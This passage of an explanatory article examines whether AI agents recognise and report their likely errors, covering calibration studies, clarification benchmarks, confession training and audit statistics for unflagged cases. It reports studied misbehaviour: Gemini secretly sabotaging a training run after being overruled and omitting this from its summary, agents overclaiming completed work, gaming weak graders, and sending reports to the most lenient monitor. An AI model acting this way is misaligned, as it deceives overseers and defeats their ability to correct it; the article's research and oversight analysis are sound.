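Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired behaviour, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then made the right choice almost every time when errors cost from two to fifty times as much as a review. It did so even on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

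This near-perfect result does not show self-knowledge, because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure and the model had learned to do a calculation with it. When the researchers removed the figure, the score fell to about 84 per cent, and the model invented an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 per cent.

Even the 84 per cent overstates how well the model can tell when it is likely to be wrong, because a rough estimate can be enough to make the correct decision. If an error is as bad as fifty reviews, the model should act only when it is at least 98 per cent likely to be right, so any estimate between 75 and 85 per cent correctly leads it to escalate. If an error is as bad as two reviews, the threshold is 50 per cent, and the same estimates correctly lead it to act. The precise estimate matters when it is close to the threshold. In that range, with an error as bad as four reviews, the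 model scored between 48 and 68 per cent. The hint also described a group of cases. Telling a model that 91 per cent of high-scoring applicants get their loans does not identify the 9 per cent who don't.

### A bound on the cost of misjudgement

Shaikh examines how much an operator can lose when an agent's estimate of its chance of success is wrong. The agent starts with its usual success rate and, at each step, raises or lowers the estimate according to a signal, such as how evenly it spreads probability over the possible next words. It hands over the work when the estimate falls below a threshold.

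Let $B$ be the true chance of success given the evidence so far, $\hat{B}$ the agent's estimate of it and $L$ the cost of an error. Shaikh proves that

$$\text{average extra cost} \le L \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|B-\hat{B}|,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over cases. In the earlier example, the agent was right 85 per cent of the time and believed 95, so the bound is £100 × 0.10 = £10 a case. That is exactly what the shop lost. If the agent had believed 99 per cent, the bound would have risen to £14, but the loss would have stayed at £10, because the agent would have made the same decision. The bound holds at the threshold where acting and escalating cost the same. Shaikh had earlier claimed it for any threshold and withdrew the claim after finding a counterexample.

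He concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for when to escalate. However, his bound measures the gap in each individual case, so it penalises poor ranking as well as poor calibration in the usual sense. He acknowledges that a small calibration error does not prove safety, although a large one does prove there is a problem. For example, the agent that always states 99.5 per cent has a calibration error of zero.

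The most damaging cases are those where the agent is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated them by giving some failures the signals of a success. As these cases rose from zero to 30 per cent of failures, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent and the escalation rate fell from 47 to 37 per cent. An operator who watched only the number of flags would have thought the agent was improving.

The simulation shows how the mathematics behaves, and real models may behave differently. Shaikh also ran a small test with two coding models on 257 programming tasks. He fitted a statistical model to the smaller one's word probabilities to predict its failures. The AUROC was 0.51 at the start of the coding model's answer, barely better than guessing, and 0.76 by the end. The method relies on the coding model's internals, which many commercial services do not expose, and the test used only one pair of models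 and one benchmark. Still, the result suggests that the information needed to flag a case may become available only after much of the work is done.

### What stronger agents expect of their own work

The models in *Act or Escalate?* are mostly small, and each made a single prediction. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents have to change real software. One agent attempted each task, and a second agent, built on the same model, estimated the first agent's chance of success before the first agent started, partway through or after it had finished.

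| | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were badly overconfident, and their ranking was close to random. Seeing the finished work did not help and may have hurt, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one task, the agent first estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because it did not know the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82 per cent after seeing a plausible-looking solution that turned out to fail.

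Calibration and ranking also differed in estimates made partway through tasks. By the halfway point, Claude's average estimate had dropped to 37 per cent, much nearer to its true success rate of 27 per cent. But its confidence fell on tasks it went on to solve as well as on those it failed, and its AUROC was 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Kaddour and colleagues then told the estimating agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30, but only because its confidence fell by about the same amount on successful and failed solutions. A simple statistical rescaling of the original estimates reduced the error to 0.01 without changing how the cases were ranked. For Claude, looking for bugs lowered confidence more on failed solutions than on successful ones and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64. This may be a real gain in ranking, but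 it was not statistically significant.

The shop's hypothetical agent has an AUROC of 0.89 if a flag counts as low confidence and no flag as high. If its AUROC were instead 0.62, and its confidence scores for sound and problem cases followed bell curves of equal width, its 2,000 least confident cases would contain about 26 of the 500 problem cases. A random selection of 2,000 would contain ten on average. A flag sensitivity of 80 per cent is therefore a strong assumption, although an agent may well rank refund cases better because refunds are much easier than rewriting software.

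Other tests also found overconfidence, but their results on ranking are less consistent. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chance of success before starting. All of them overestimated it, GLM-5.2 by 13 to 15 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. Their estimates were lower on the harder of two benchmarks, but fell by less than their success rates did. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found confidence consistently above success, but describes the scores as useful for ranking. An operator would have to test its own agent on its own cases to know which finding applies.

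Training can improve an agent's estimate of whether it will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state, at every step of a task, its chance of eventually succeeding. If the stated confidence is $c$, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is $1-(c-Y)^2$. The average reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of success, so overstating confidence lowers it. In a simulated household where the agent acted live, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12.

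Ranking improved less, with AUROC in the first few steps rising by 0.05 to 0.10. Hathidara also separated two abilities that a single score combines. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task were going wrong. A refund agent with the same strengths would learn to report low confidence on photographs of stains, but would have trouble identifying the photograph it had misread.

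### How often agents ask, and about what

Agents that take actions express doubt mostly by stopping to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of its stops, Claude paused to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent.

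Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments and ask unnecessary questions. That caution is justified because the study counted questions without establishing which sessions needed one, and Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping. At most, the pattern shows that the agent can distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, as Hathidara's small model also learned to do.

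The shop's figures show that the number of flags is a poor measure of how well an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent doubles its flags to 4,000 by picking 2,000 more cases at random from the unflagged ones. It would look twice as careful, but the extra reviews would cost £10,000 and find only about two more problem cases.

A proper test has to establish which questions were worth asking. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built one from 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. An operator knows facts missing from the agent's records and reveals them only in reply to a specific question. Optimisation software determines which facts matter by looking for a single plan that is best whether or not a given fact is true. If one exists, asking about that fact cannot improve the decision. Many of the facts that matter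 have a "twin" that sounds just as important but does not affect the best plan. In one task, the agent needs to know that the first vehicle must be back by 10:00, while a similar deadline for the second makes no difference.

Before submitting their first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned between 39 and 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and between 32 and 41 per cent of the twins, so they chose questions only slightly better than an agent that could not tell the two apart. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked the most questions, about eight per task, yet 58 per cent of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On the larger tasks that made up most of the rest of the benchmark, it asked about eleven questions and still learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered. Its plans were nearly perfect when it received every fact in advance, so its failures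 came from not finding out what it needed to know.

The rules make the test harder than ordinary work in one respect, because an agent that asks "is there anything else I should know?" gets no useful answer, whereas a helpful colleague would mention the deadline. But Tang and colleagues also watched 19 people play the operator, and they were less forthcoming than the simulated users common in such tests. After a wrong plan, 43 per cent of these people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

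In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on programming tasks and database queries. They took 300 tasks that strong models could usually solve and planted three to five "blockers" in each. A blocker was missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that an agent could neither look up nor guess. One task, for example, was to find the number of "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated person questions, but the person answered only those about a blocker. The table gives the share of blockers each agent asked about, which resembles flag sensitivity, and the share of its questions that were relevant, which resembles flag precision.

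| | Blockers found (databases) | Relevant questions (databases) | Blockers found (programming) | Relevant questions (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

No model found more than 61 per cent of the blockers. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91 per cent of the database tasks when it had all the information and 39 per cent when it had to ask. No model solved more than 10 per cent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. These success rates make the weakness look somewhat worse than it is, because an agent that misses one blocker out of four fails the whole task. The precision figures would not apply to the shop either, because every task in the benchmark has something wrong with it, compared with one refund in two hundred. Newer models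 have replaced all four models tested, but GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the planning tasks suggest that the difficulty persists.

Claude sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so an agent that does not raise a blocker may still have noticed it. After Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant ones, the model found more blockers and asked better questions. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. This is better evidence of a general skill than the fine-tuning result in *Act or Escalate?*, because nobody told the model where the gaps were.

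Agents often cannot tell what information is missing before they start work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude only the description of a database task, without access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about dropped from 61 to 11 per cent. Yet on long tasks, answers become less useful the later they arrive. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers gave agents missing information at chosen points in more than 6,000 runs. Clarifying the goal barely helped after the first 10 per cent of the work, while clarifying the inputs stayed useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, any clarification led to worse results than never asking.

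This matters less for refunds, which take a few steps and can wait overnight for a reviewer. On a long task, an agent that keeps working while it waits for an answer may build most of the result on a wrong guess before anyone replies.

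## Whether an agent reports what it knows

An agent may recognise a problem and still not flag it, as Claude sometimes did in Trinh and colleagues' tests. Better calibration would not have helped in those cases, because the agent already knew it was likely to be wrong.

### Three causes of a missing flag

Suppose a customer returns a coat, but the photograph shows a different coat from the one ordered. The agent pays the refund and raises no flag. It may not have noticed the difference. It may have noticed but decided that the shop would not care, since colours often look odd in photographs. Or it may have noticed, expected a reviewer to stop the refund, and kept quiet so that the case would close. In all three cases, the log shows a paid refund and no flag.

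The shop needs to know the cause because the remedies differ. An agent that overlooked the coat needs a better way to compare photographs, while one that thought the difference trivial needs clearer instructions about what to report. Such instructions won't do much for an agent that hid the difference, because it already knew the shop would want to hear about it.

Several kinds of evidence can help to tell the causes apart. The table shows what one would expect to see:

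| | Did not notice | Thought it not worth raising | Concealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's written reasoning | No mention of the problem | Mentions the problem and dismisses it | Mentions the problem and a reason to hide it |
| A direct question afterwards | Finds the problem on rechecking, if at all | Describes it readily | May admit it or deny it |
| The same case again, with a clearer rule on what to flag | Little change | Raises a flag | Little change |

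Reviewers can rarely rely on one piece of evidence. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that shows why. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played a research agent at an AI company, where the project lead had overruled its objection to a training experiment. Gemini then replaced a data file with zeros, so the training run finished normally but did not make the intended change. Its summary reported success and left out the zeros. Gemini disclosed them only when the project lead asked whether the summary had missed any local changes.

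Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, so it should "intervene subtly". Later, just before writing the summary, it reasoned that its instructions were to summarise the operations and that it need not mention the zeros. The earlier reasoning is strong evidence of concealment. An operator who kept only the final step would have lost that evidence and could have taken the omission for an honest view that the detail didn't belong in the summary. Lynch and colleagues treat written reasoning with caution, because it may not reflect what drove the behaviour.

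Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, in a single run. These rates are weak evidence of how often models interfere in ordinary work, because the researchers were searching for scenarios that produced failures and had refined this one partly by testing it on Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

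### Unfinished work reported as finished

Coding agents provide better evidence about everyday reporting, because their logs record which files they opened and which commands they ran. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the logs that preceded them. They found that 37 per cent of the reports contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or did not support.

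In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the old version.

In both cases the agent had done real work and had evidence of success, but the evidence was about something else. This looks more like an oversight than concealment, although Yang and colleagues did not try to establish intent. When they gave an automated checker the reports and the earlier logs, it caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, so the evidence against a false claim was usually available.

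In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test. They asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code, and to report how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers counted a whole file as opened if a single distinctive line from it appeared in the agent's tool results.

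Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of those incomplete runs they claimed a full review, and in another 28 per cent they did not disclose that the review was incomplete. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| | Opened every file | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap | Incomplete runs: did not mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
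|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |

Grok left users uninformed in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews, mostly by saying nothing. A refund agent fails the same way when it doesn't raise a flag. Counting only false statements would miss these omissions and rank Grok well ahead of the others.

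The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 per cent of these defects, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 per cent, but their users knew that some files remained unread.

The prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so an agent could hardly have thought unread files were not worth mentioning. It may have lost track of what it had read, or known and misreported it. Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent. They made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so their rates probably overstate how often it happens in short, routine work such as refunds.

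Developers have begun to look for the problem themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, the 2026 system cards (published safety assessments) for Anthropic's Claude 5 models include scores for false claims that a task is complete. Anthropic also acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents, the agents it delegates work to, without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work.

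### How training and management can reward silence

An agent can learn to keep quiet without anyone intending it. Suppose its training deducts £5 for every needless flag and £100 for every missed problem that somebody discovers. Let $p$ be the chance that a case is a problem and $d$ the chance that a missed problem comes to light. Flagging is the better choice only when

$$p \times d \times 100 > (1-p) \times 5.$$

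If every missed problem is later found, the agent does best to flag any case with more than about a 5 per cent chance of being a problem. If only one in ten is found, the threshold rises to 33 per cent. If the shop audits 1,000 of its 98,000 unflagged cases and has no other way of finding mistakes, it finds about one missed problem in a hundred, and the agent does best to flag a case only when it is at least 83 per cent sure that something is wrong.

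The shop could correct this by raising the penalty for a discovered miss to about £9,800, to make up for the 97 or so that nobody finds. But the agent would then learn slowly and erratically, because it would have only about one discovered miss a month to learn from. Hospitals and taxpayers have the same incentive to leave things out of their own reports.

Most operators do not train their agents, but their choices can have the same effect as training. An operator that keeps whichever of two versions sends less work to reviewers, or rewrites the instructions until the review queue shrinks, may be selecting for an agent that reports fewer of the problems it notices.

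Smyth and colleagues suggest that something similar explains false claims of completion. As tasks get harder, finishing them takes more effort, but claiming to have finished them still takes little. If the people or models grading the work cannot tell whether it was finished, they may score an honest admission of failure below a confident false claim. OpenAI has blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

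The researchers did not test whether bad incentives caused the behaviour, and they offer another explanation that involves no reward for false reports. If training tasks were easy enough that models always finished them, reporting success and achieving it would have earned the same reward every time. A model could have learned either habit, and the difference would appear only on harder tasks.

### Confessions

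One reply to the incentive argument is to reward honest reporting separately from the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer:

1. The model answers the user in the ordinary way, and training rewards the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
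2. A system message then asks for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
4. A separate model scores the report for completeness and accuracy. It does not need to know in advance whether the answer broke any rules.
5. The score affects only the training of the confession. An admission of cheating cannot reduce the reward for the answer, and a successful denial cannot increase it.

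In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. These labels could fool a grader that did not count the words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI studied this kind of cheating by training both a model's answers and its confessions with a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to deceive the judge in its answers, so its apparent accuracy rose while its true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

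Even when the method works, people find out only after the model has broken the rule. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computation and data.

### What the 4.4 per cent figure measures

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour and reported an average "false negative" rate of 4.4 per cent. OpenAI defines a false negative as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing, so the figure is a share of all responses, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. Quartz instead took it to be how often the model fails to confess when it breaks the rules.

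The detailed results confirm this. Mitra (2026), in *OpenAI's Confessions Paper Has a Blind Spot. Here's What Fills It*, reproduces figures for eight of the twelve tests. The table below shows four of them, and its last column multiplies the violation rate by the share of violations that went unconfessed.

| | Broke the rules | Confessed after breaking them | Broke the rules and did not confess |
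|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on an impossible task | 89.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Secretly violating a rule | 13.7% | 62.8% | 5.1% |
| Inventing answers to general-knowledge questions | 50.2% | 80.9% | 9.6% |
| Following ordinary instructions | 4.2% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

The last column averages 3.7 per cent across all eight tests, close to OpenAI's 4.4 per cent. By contrast, the model did not confess to 22 per cent of its violations on average. Mitra puts the average confession rate at about 74 per cent, which would leave roughly 26 per cent of violations unconfessed, about six times the figure Quartz reported.

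The two rates differ most when violations are rare. On ordinary instructions, only 3.3 per cent of responses contained an unconfessed violation, but the model did not confess 78 per cent of its violations. In the shop, where 0.5 per cent of cases are problems, an agent that never admitted anything would have a false negative rate of 0.5 per cent by OpenAI's definition. An operator therefore needs the confession rate among actual violations, which corresponds to flag sensitivity.

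False confessions also matter because they send reviewers needless cases. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model wrongly admitted to inventing something in 11 per cent of its responses on five tests of factual accuracy. This figure is approximate because the four outcomes in the summary do not add up to 100 per cent. If the shop's agent made false confessions in 10 per cent of sound cases, it would add 9,950 cases a month, nearly five times the current queue. At 1 per cent, it would add 995, which the shop might well accept in order to find more of the 100 missed problems.

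### Training a model to admit its mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method, which they call self-report fine-tuning. They wrote 385 school-level factual questions and made two short conversations from each. In one, the model answers correctly and says yes when the user asks whether the answer was true. In the other, it answers wrongly and admits this when asked. They trained GPT-4.1 on all 770 conversations, including the wrong answers, so that it would make mistakes of its own to admit.

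They then tested whether this carried over to something much more serious. They gave the model an ordinary task and a hidden objective, and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book travel for a group of visitors and choose only American Airlines, even though the flights cost far more. In another, it planned a day trip and secretly shared the user's location with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal.

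Before training, the model always denied having a secret objective. After training, it almost always admitted having one, and it made false admissions in no more than 1 per cent of runs where it had none. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secrets it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98. When questioned further, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

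This is a striking result for such simple training, since none of the 770 conversations involved secrets or tools. But the secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text it had been given. A goal picked up in training would be harder to report. The admissions also concerned what the model had been told to do, whether or not it had done it. Li and colleagues found that the model admitted less when asked whether its behaviour could cause harm, partly because some of the secret objectives were undesirable without being clearly harmful. The wording of the question therefore matters, and an operator who is unaware of what went wrong may not ask the right one.

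### Whether honesty is the easiest course

The case for confessions depends on honesty being easier for a model than lying convincingly, and researchers at OpenAI argue that it usually is. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward on average. When the model later has to confess, a lie might again fool the judge half the time, but an honest confession can show exactly how the model cheated, which the judge can easily confirm. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, they earn more reward on average than lies.

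The argument is strong when a judge can easily check an admission. If the model points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, even a weak judge can count them. The argument is weaker when the problem is subtle. Suppose a judge would find a hidden fault only 1 per cent of the time but would mistake an honest explanation of it for an inaccurate one 10 per cent of the time. A model that left out the fault would then score higher on average than one that explained it, and could still make its confession look thorough by listing a few trivial faults.

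OpenAI's researchers report that most failures to confess come from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model did not recognise. This suggests that the model seldom lies in its confessions, but it also means that confessions don't catch mistakes the agent fails to notice. After training, the main change was that the model more often stated that it had failed to follow an instruction, where it had previously expressed uncertainty. The improvement may therefore come partly from more definite reports rather than greater honesty. On one test, where the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a consequence, it often admitted the wrong answers but not the motive.

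Developers also have to keep the reward for confessing separate from the reward for behaviour. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the behaviour that models confess to. Such training favours models that behave badly and deny it as well as models that behave well and confess honestly. An operator would create the same problem by replacing whichever version of an agent admitted the most mistakes.

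### From answering to volunteering

With confessions and self-report fine-tuning, the agent reports when asked, but it has to raise a flag unprompted while it works. For refunds, the shop can work around this by automatically asking the agent at the end of each case, before any money goes out. A long task is harder, because the damage may be done before anyone asks for a confession. Asking after every step would help, but it would slow the work and create more chances for false confessions.

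Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether models volunteer reports of their own misbehaviour during a task. They gave four models a tool for reporting to an AI or human monitor, then provoked misbehaviour, for example by placing a hint or a supposedly leaked answer beside a mathematics problem. They used another model, GPT-5, to identify from the full record which cases warranted a report.

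When reporting was optional, the models made about 16 reports for every 100 cases that deserved one. When the instructions required at least one use of the reporting tools, the average rose to 87. When the instructions tied the model's evaluation to using the tools, it reached 147, because the models also reported minor matters that did not need it. An operator who rewards reporting may get more reports without learning about the serious problems.

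Golchin and Wetter say that the models never reported a high-severity case, but they also describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash reporting one as low-severity, so part of the problem may be that models understate how serious a case is. The researchers attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, on the grounds that all four models are good at using tools. But the test does not separate unwillingness from failure to notice, since a model can know how to use a reporting tool and still not notice that a hint has influenced its answer.

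The models also tended to report to whichever monitor seemed most lenient. When they could choose between an AI monitor and junior, senior and lead human reviewers, they sent most reports to the AI or the junior reviewer and almost none to the lead. The shop can avoid this by deciding itself who receives each flag.

Training can encourage agents to report what they know. Golchin and Wetter cite an experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained agents to use a tool call to report their own scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their users did not set. The training reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. A refund agent would have to learn to report less clear-cut cases, since a photograph that seems to show the wrong coat may be the result of fraud, a packing mistake or bad lighting.

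## What a random sample of unflagged cases can prove

Training may make agents more willing to report their mistakes, but an operator still has to find out how many problem cases its own agent leaves unflagged. In the running example, 100 of the 98,000 unflagged cases are problem cases, but the shop does not know that.

### Why checking only flagged cases misleads

If the shop calculates flag sensitivity from its review records, which contain only flagged cases, the result appears to be 100 per cent because the agent flagged all 400 problem cases in them. The true figure is 80 per cent. The agent also appears unable to recognise sound cases, because it flagged all 1,600 in the records. It actually left 97,900 of the 99,500 sound cases unflagged.

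Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It occurs when the result of a cheaper test determines which patients get the definitive one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same two errors: if doctors verify only the positive results, they overestimate the cheaper test's sensitivity and underestimate its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

Screening for prostate cancer is a typical example. Doctors measure the level of a protein called PSA in the blood and recommend a biopsy only if it is above a threshold. They can therefore work out what share of men with a high level have cancer, which corresponds to flag precision. But *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* points out that doctors have little information about men below the threshold, so they cannot tell what share of all cancers the test detects.

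Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Robert Greenes and Colin Begg reviewed 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26 per cent had verification bias their authors had not recognised.

In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a correction. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and uses it to estimate how many unverified patients have it too. The calculation is done separately for each test result, so it needs at least some verified patients who tested negative. At the shop, it would work like this:

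1. Auditors check 1,000 unflagged cases and find one problem case, a rate of 0.1 per cent.
2. The shop applies this rate to all 98,000 unflagged cases and estimates that the agent missed 98.
3. It adds the 400 problem cases that the agent flagged, which makes 498 in total.
4. It divides 400 by 498 and gets a flag sensitivity of 80 per cent.

This estimate is right only by luck. If the auditors had found no problem cases, it would have been 100 per cent, and if they had found two, it would have been 67 per cent. With 100 missed cases among the 98,000, auditors who check 1,000 will find none 36 per cent of the time, one 37 per cent of the time and two or more 27 per cent of the time. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias* also concluded from simulations that such corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives.

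The correction also assumes that the unflagged cases that were checked resemble those that weren't. That assumption would fail if the shop checked only cases that led to complaints. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report receiving too much.

The shop also can't treat a case as sound just because nobody complained. In a well-known study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of an embolism. That was a reasonable substitute because an untreated embolism may well cause symptoms, but the shop may never discover that it paid a refund to a thief.

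### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

The comparison in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has this weakness. It compares real coding sessions in which the user approved each action with sessions in auto mode, where a monitor replaces the user's approval. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

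These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review. The sessions took place in May and June 2026, on accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model then graded each session on how explicitly the user had requested the action and on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10. The comparison counts harm rated 7 or above, such as deleting rows from a production database.

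The two figures are therefore closer to flag precision than to the rate of harm in each mode. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so auto mode could have the higher rate of harm. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 6.3 per cent of them contained serious harm, that would be 63 sessions. If it flagged 4,000 auto-mode sessions and 2.4 per cent of them contained serious harm, that would be 96. Auto mode would then have the lower percentage but about 50 per cent more sessions with serious harm, not counting any that the pipeline missed.

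The pipeline might plausibly flag more auto-mode sessions. Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work alone for longer, and a longer session gives the pipeline more chances to flag something trivial. These extra flags would lower the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm without preventing any harm. The pipeline may also miss the same kinds of harm as the monitor, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. If the pipeline instead flagged fewer auto-mode sessions, the figures would understate auto mode's advantage.

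None of this shows that manual approval is safer, and Anthropic has other evidence for auto mode, including an experiment in which it planted a known number of dangerous commands. Anthropic could make the production comparison informative by reporting how many sessions of each kind the pipeline examined and flagged, then grading a random sample of the unflagged ones. A model does the grading, so Anthropic might be able to afford a sample of many thousands, but the shop can't afford one that large if people have to do its audits.

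### What a clean sample proves

Auditors can correct partial verification bias by checking a random sample of the cases that the agent did not flag. Lawyers do this when software sorts the documents in a lawsuit. They read a random sample of the documents that the software set aside as irrelevant, looking for relevant ones that eluded the search, and call this an elusion test. The elusion rate is the share of the set-aside documents that are relevant, and it corresponds to the residual rate.

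The selection has to be random. An auditor who takes the first 500 cases of the month can miss a fault that began in the third week, and one who skips long files can miss errors that occur in complicated cases. The selection should also happen after the agent has finished the cases, so that it cannot treat the selected ones differently.

Suppose the shop's auditors check 500 of the 98,000 unflagged cases. Each of the 100 missed problem cases has a chance of 500 in 98,000, or about 0.5 per cent, of being in the sample. The chance that none of them is there is about

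$$\left(1-\frac{500}{98{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.60.$$

So in three months out of five, the auditors will find nothing wrong. In the other two, they will overestimate how many problem cases the agent missed, which is actually 100. Each case in the sample represents 196 unflagged cases, so finding one problem case gives an estimate of 196, and finding two gives 392.

A clean sample does rule out very high residual rates. Let $r$ be the residual rate and $n$ the number of cases in the sample. If the sample is small compared with the number of unflagged cases, the chance of finding no problem cases is about $(1-r)^n$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $r$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

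$$(1-r)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $r$ is small, $\ln(1-r)$ is very close to $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if a random sample of 500 unflagged cases contains no problem cases, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the problem rate is about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. At that rate, 98,000 unflagged cases would include about 585 problem cases. If the flags caught 400 and missed 585, they would have caught only 41 per cent of all problem cases.

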